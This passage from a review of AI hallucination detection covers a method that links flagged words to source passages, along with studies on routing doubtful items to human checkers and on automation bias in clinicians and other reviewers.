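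Written explanations partly replaced reading the documents. 83% of the people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those who had one. The explanations didn't significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict. Across all groups, participants used 36% of the wrong verdicts. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they improved people's decisions.

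Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources, and many participants said they wanted them. Some looked for other signs of reliability, such as whether a document contained statistics. A tool that shows a passage should also show where it came from, or readers may trust a weak source because it contains numbers.

### Linking a marked word to its source

In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, released in August 2026, Miyu Yamada and Yuki Arase explain how the word-hiding encoder described earlier links each mark to a passage:

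1. The program replaces one token of the answer with a blank.
2. The encoder reads the source and the answer together, and computes a list of numbers for the blank and for each token in the source.
3. The program finds the source token whose numbers are most similar to the blank's.
4. If the similarity is below 0.68, it marks the hidden token as unsupported. In either case, the matching source token shows the reader where to look.

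For a word made up of several tokens, the program marks the word only if all of them score too low.

Nobody had to label which source passage matches which word. During training, the program hides whole phrases and puts two blanks in place of each. It matches one blank to the start of a source passage and the other to the end, and adds the two similarities to get a total, c. The training penalty is

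max(0, c − 0.8) for an unsupported phrase

max(0, 1.4 − c) for a supported one

A phrase with a total of 1.2 has a penalty of 0.4 if it is unsupported and 0.2 if it is supported. Training therefore pushes totals below 0.8 for unsupported phrases and above 1.4 for supported ones.

Yamada and Arase compared the method with LettuceDetect, which also labels tokens but doesn't link them to a source passage. The table shows character scores on the RAGTruth answers and summaries.

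| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions, new method | 41% | 83% | 0.55 |
| Answers to questions, LettuceDetect | 67% | 62% | 0.64 |
| Summaries, new method | 43% | 38% | 0.40 |
| Summaries, LettuceDetect | 60% | 36% | 0.45 |

The new method finds more of the unsupported text, especially in answers to questions, but it also marks much more correct text. Its main weakness is text that contradicts the source, where it caught only 16–18% of the characters, compared with at least 76% in details that the source didn't mention. A contradiction usually closely matches a passage in the source, so the similarity is high even though the facts differ.

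In one answer, the method correctly marked "twenty" in a statement about the size of employers and linked it to "four" in the source's phrase "four to fifteen employees". Another answer said that an association had "urged" certain laws that, according to the source, it opposed. The method linked the right words but didn't mark the error, because the surrounding text was so similar. If the source were an accurate biography of Lovelace, both errors in the reply would be contradictions, so the method could easily miss them.

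One author also checked the links for 700 words from 70 answers. For 455 of the 588 supported words (77%), the best match was the exact evidence or was in a relevant sentence. The results for unsupported words are harder to interpret because a link to a comma or a word such as "the" could get full marks if the source contained nothing relevant, even though it wouldn't help a reader.

A linked passage should help most with contradictions, because the reader can see both versions. The sample had 41 words in contradictions. The method marked nine of them, and only five of those had a useful link. It also wrongly marked 74 supported words, more than the 68 unsupported words it found.

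A developer could instead use a more accurate detector to choose the marks and this method to find the passages. This combination would still be slow for long answers, because the encoder has to process the source and answer again for every token. No one has tested whether readers catch more errors with these links, and a check by one author isn't enough to show how useful they would be.

### Using the scores without showing them

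Another option is to use the detector's scores only to choose which passages a person checks. The person would see the passage and perhaps some evidence, but no mark or score. A wrong score could then waste the person's time, but it couldn't suggest that a particular word was false.

Routing also leaves more time for each passage. Several people can vote on each hard case with about as much work as having one person check everything. In the Google DeepMind study, six ratings for each of the 280 hard sentences come to 1,680, fewer than the 1,918 needed to rate every sentence once.

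The main risk is that nobody sees the errors the detector misses. In the Google DeepMind study, the AI gave about 236 wrong verdicts, judging by its accuracy figures. Routing sent about 111 of these to people and left the other 125 in place. Even in the version that reached 91.3%, roughly three quarters of the remaining mistakes were in sentences that no rater was asked to check.

The 2,000 spans that people judged for Zhang and colleagues show a similar gap. The training labels for their probe marked 291 of the spans as highly uncertain. Of those, 77.7% were false, but 8.6% of the remaining spans were false too. A person who checked only the highly uncertain spans would therefore see about 226 of the 373 errors and miss the other 147. A probe only predicts these labels, so it would probably miss more.

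Routing makes the most sense when nobody could read everything. If an editor catches half the errors in a full reading, and the chosen passages contain 70% of them, reading only those passages with the same care would catch 35%. To do better than a full reading, the editor would have to catch more than 71% of the errors in the chosen passages. Extra time or a second reader might make that possible.

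### How well routing has worked

Later studies have found smaller gains than Google DeepMind did. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on questions ranging from science to spotting deception. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% for GPT-5 mini alone to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor way to identify them. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

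Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement, partly because they chose tasks that models often got wrong. Three unaided raters voting together were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Always choosing whichever was right would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. Yet across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and other settings, routing was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the person and the model. This average is biased in favor of routing, because it uses whichever routing rule did best on the test questions in each case.

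Xu and colleagues suggested activation probes as a way to find errors that a model makes confidently. Shi and colleagues tried this with a linear probe on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The probe used the activations at the end of each answer to estimate whether the answer was correct. The system used the raters' answer if their confidence was higher than the probe's estimate. The table shows accuracy on the seven tasks that had probe scores.

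| Task | Model alone | People alone | Routed with the probe | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply a user preferred | 41.0% | 46.1% | 48.3% | 62.1% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 40.3% | 39.9% | 40.3% | 56.7% |
| Facts that need a web search | 7.9% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Deception | 36.9% | 46.9% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| Bias and fairness | 48.3% | 37.9% | 46.6% | 65.5% |
| Unsafe plans | 76.9% | 84.7% | 82.6% | 90.8% |
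| Sabotage by AI agents | 63.8% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 83.8% |

Routing with the probe beat both the model and the people on only two tasks, by 2.2 points and 0.8 points, and either gain could be due to chance. But this probe judged whole answers to questions, many of which weren't about facts. A token-level probe that picks out doubtful names and dates in a long answer might do better, though no one seems to have published a test of one used this way.

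### What to tell the person

Hiding a score doesn't guarantee that people will judge the text as if there were no AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with severe breathing problems. When the AI was wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time without its predictions and 50% of the time with them. Replacing those predictions with the message "the model defers to you" recovered some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then failed to give needed treatments more often than they did with no AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had been told otherwise.

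A similar message helped in a simpler task. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, had people look for animals in photographs that an AI found difficult. People were more accurate when they knew that the AI had passed the photograph to them but couldn't see its guess. Each photograph needed one decision, while the clinicians made three per patient and could still see the AI's other predictions.

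An editor who knows that a tool selects only suspicious passages may likewise expect an error in each one. Mixing in randomly chosen passages with low scores, without saying which they are, would weaken that expectation. It would also show how many errors the tool misses. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, 100 spans drawn at random from those not rated highly uncertain would contain about nine errors.
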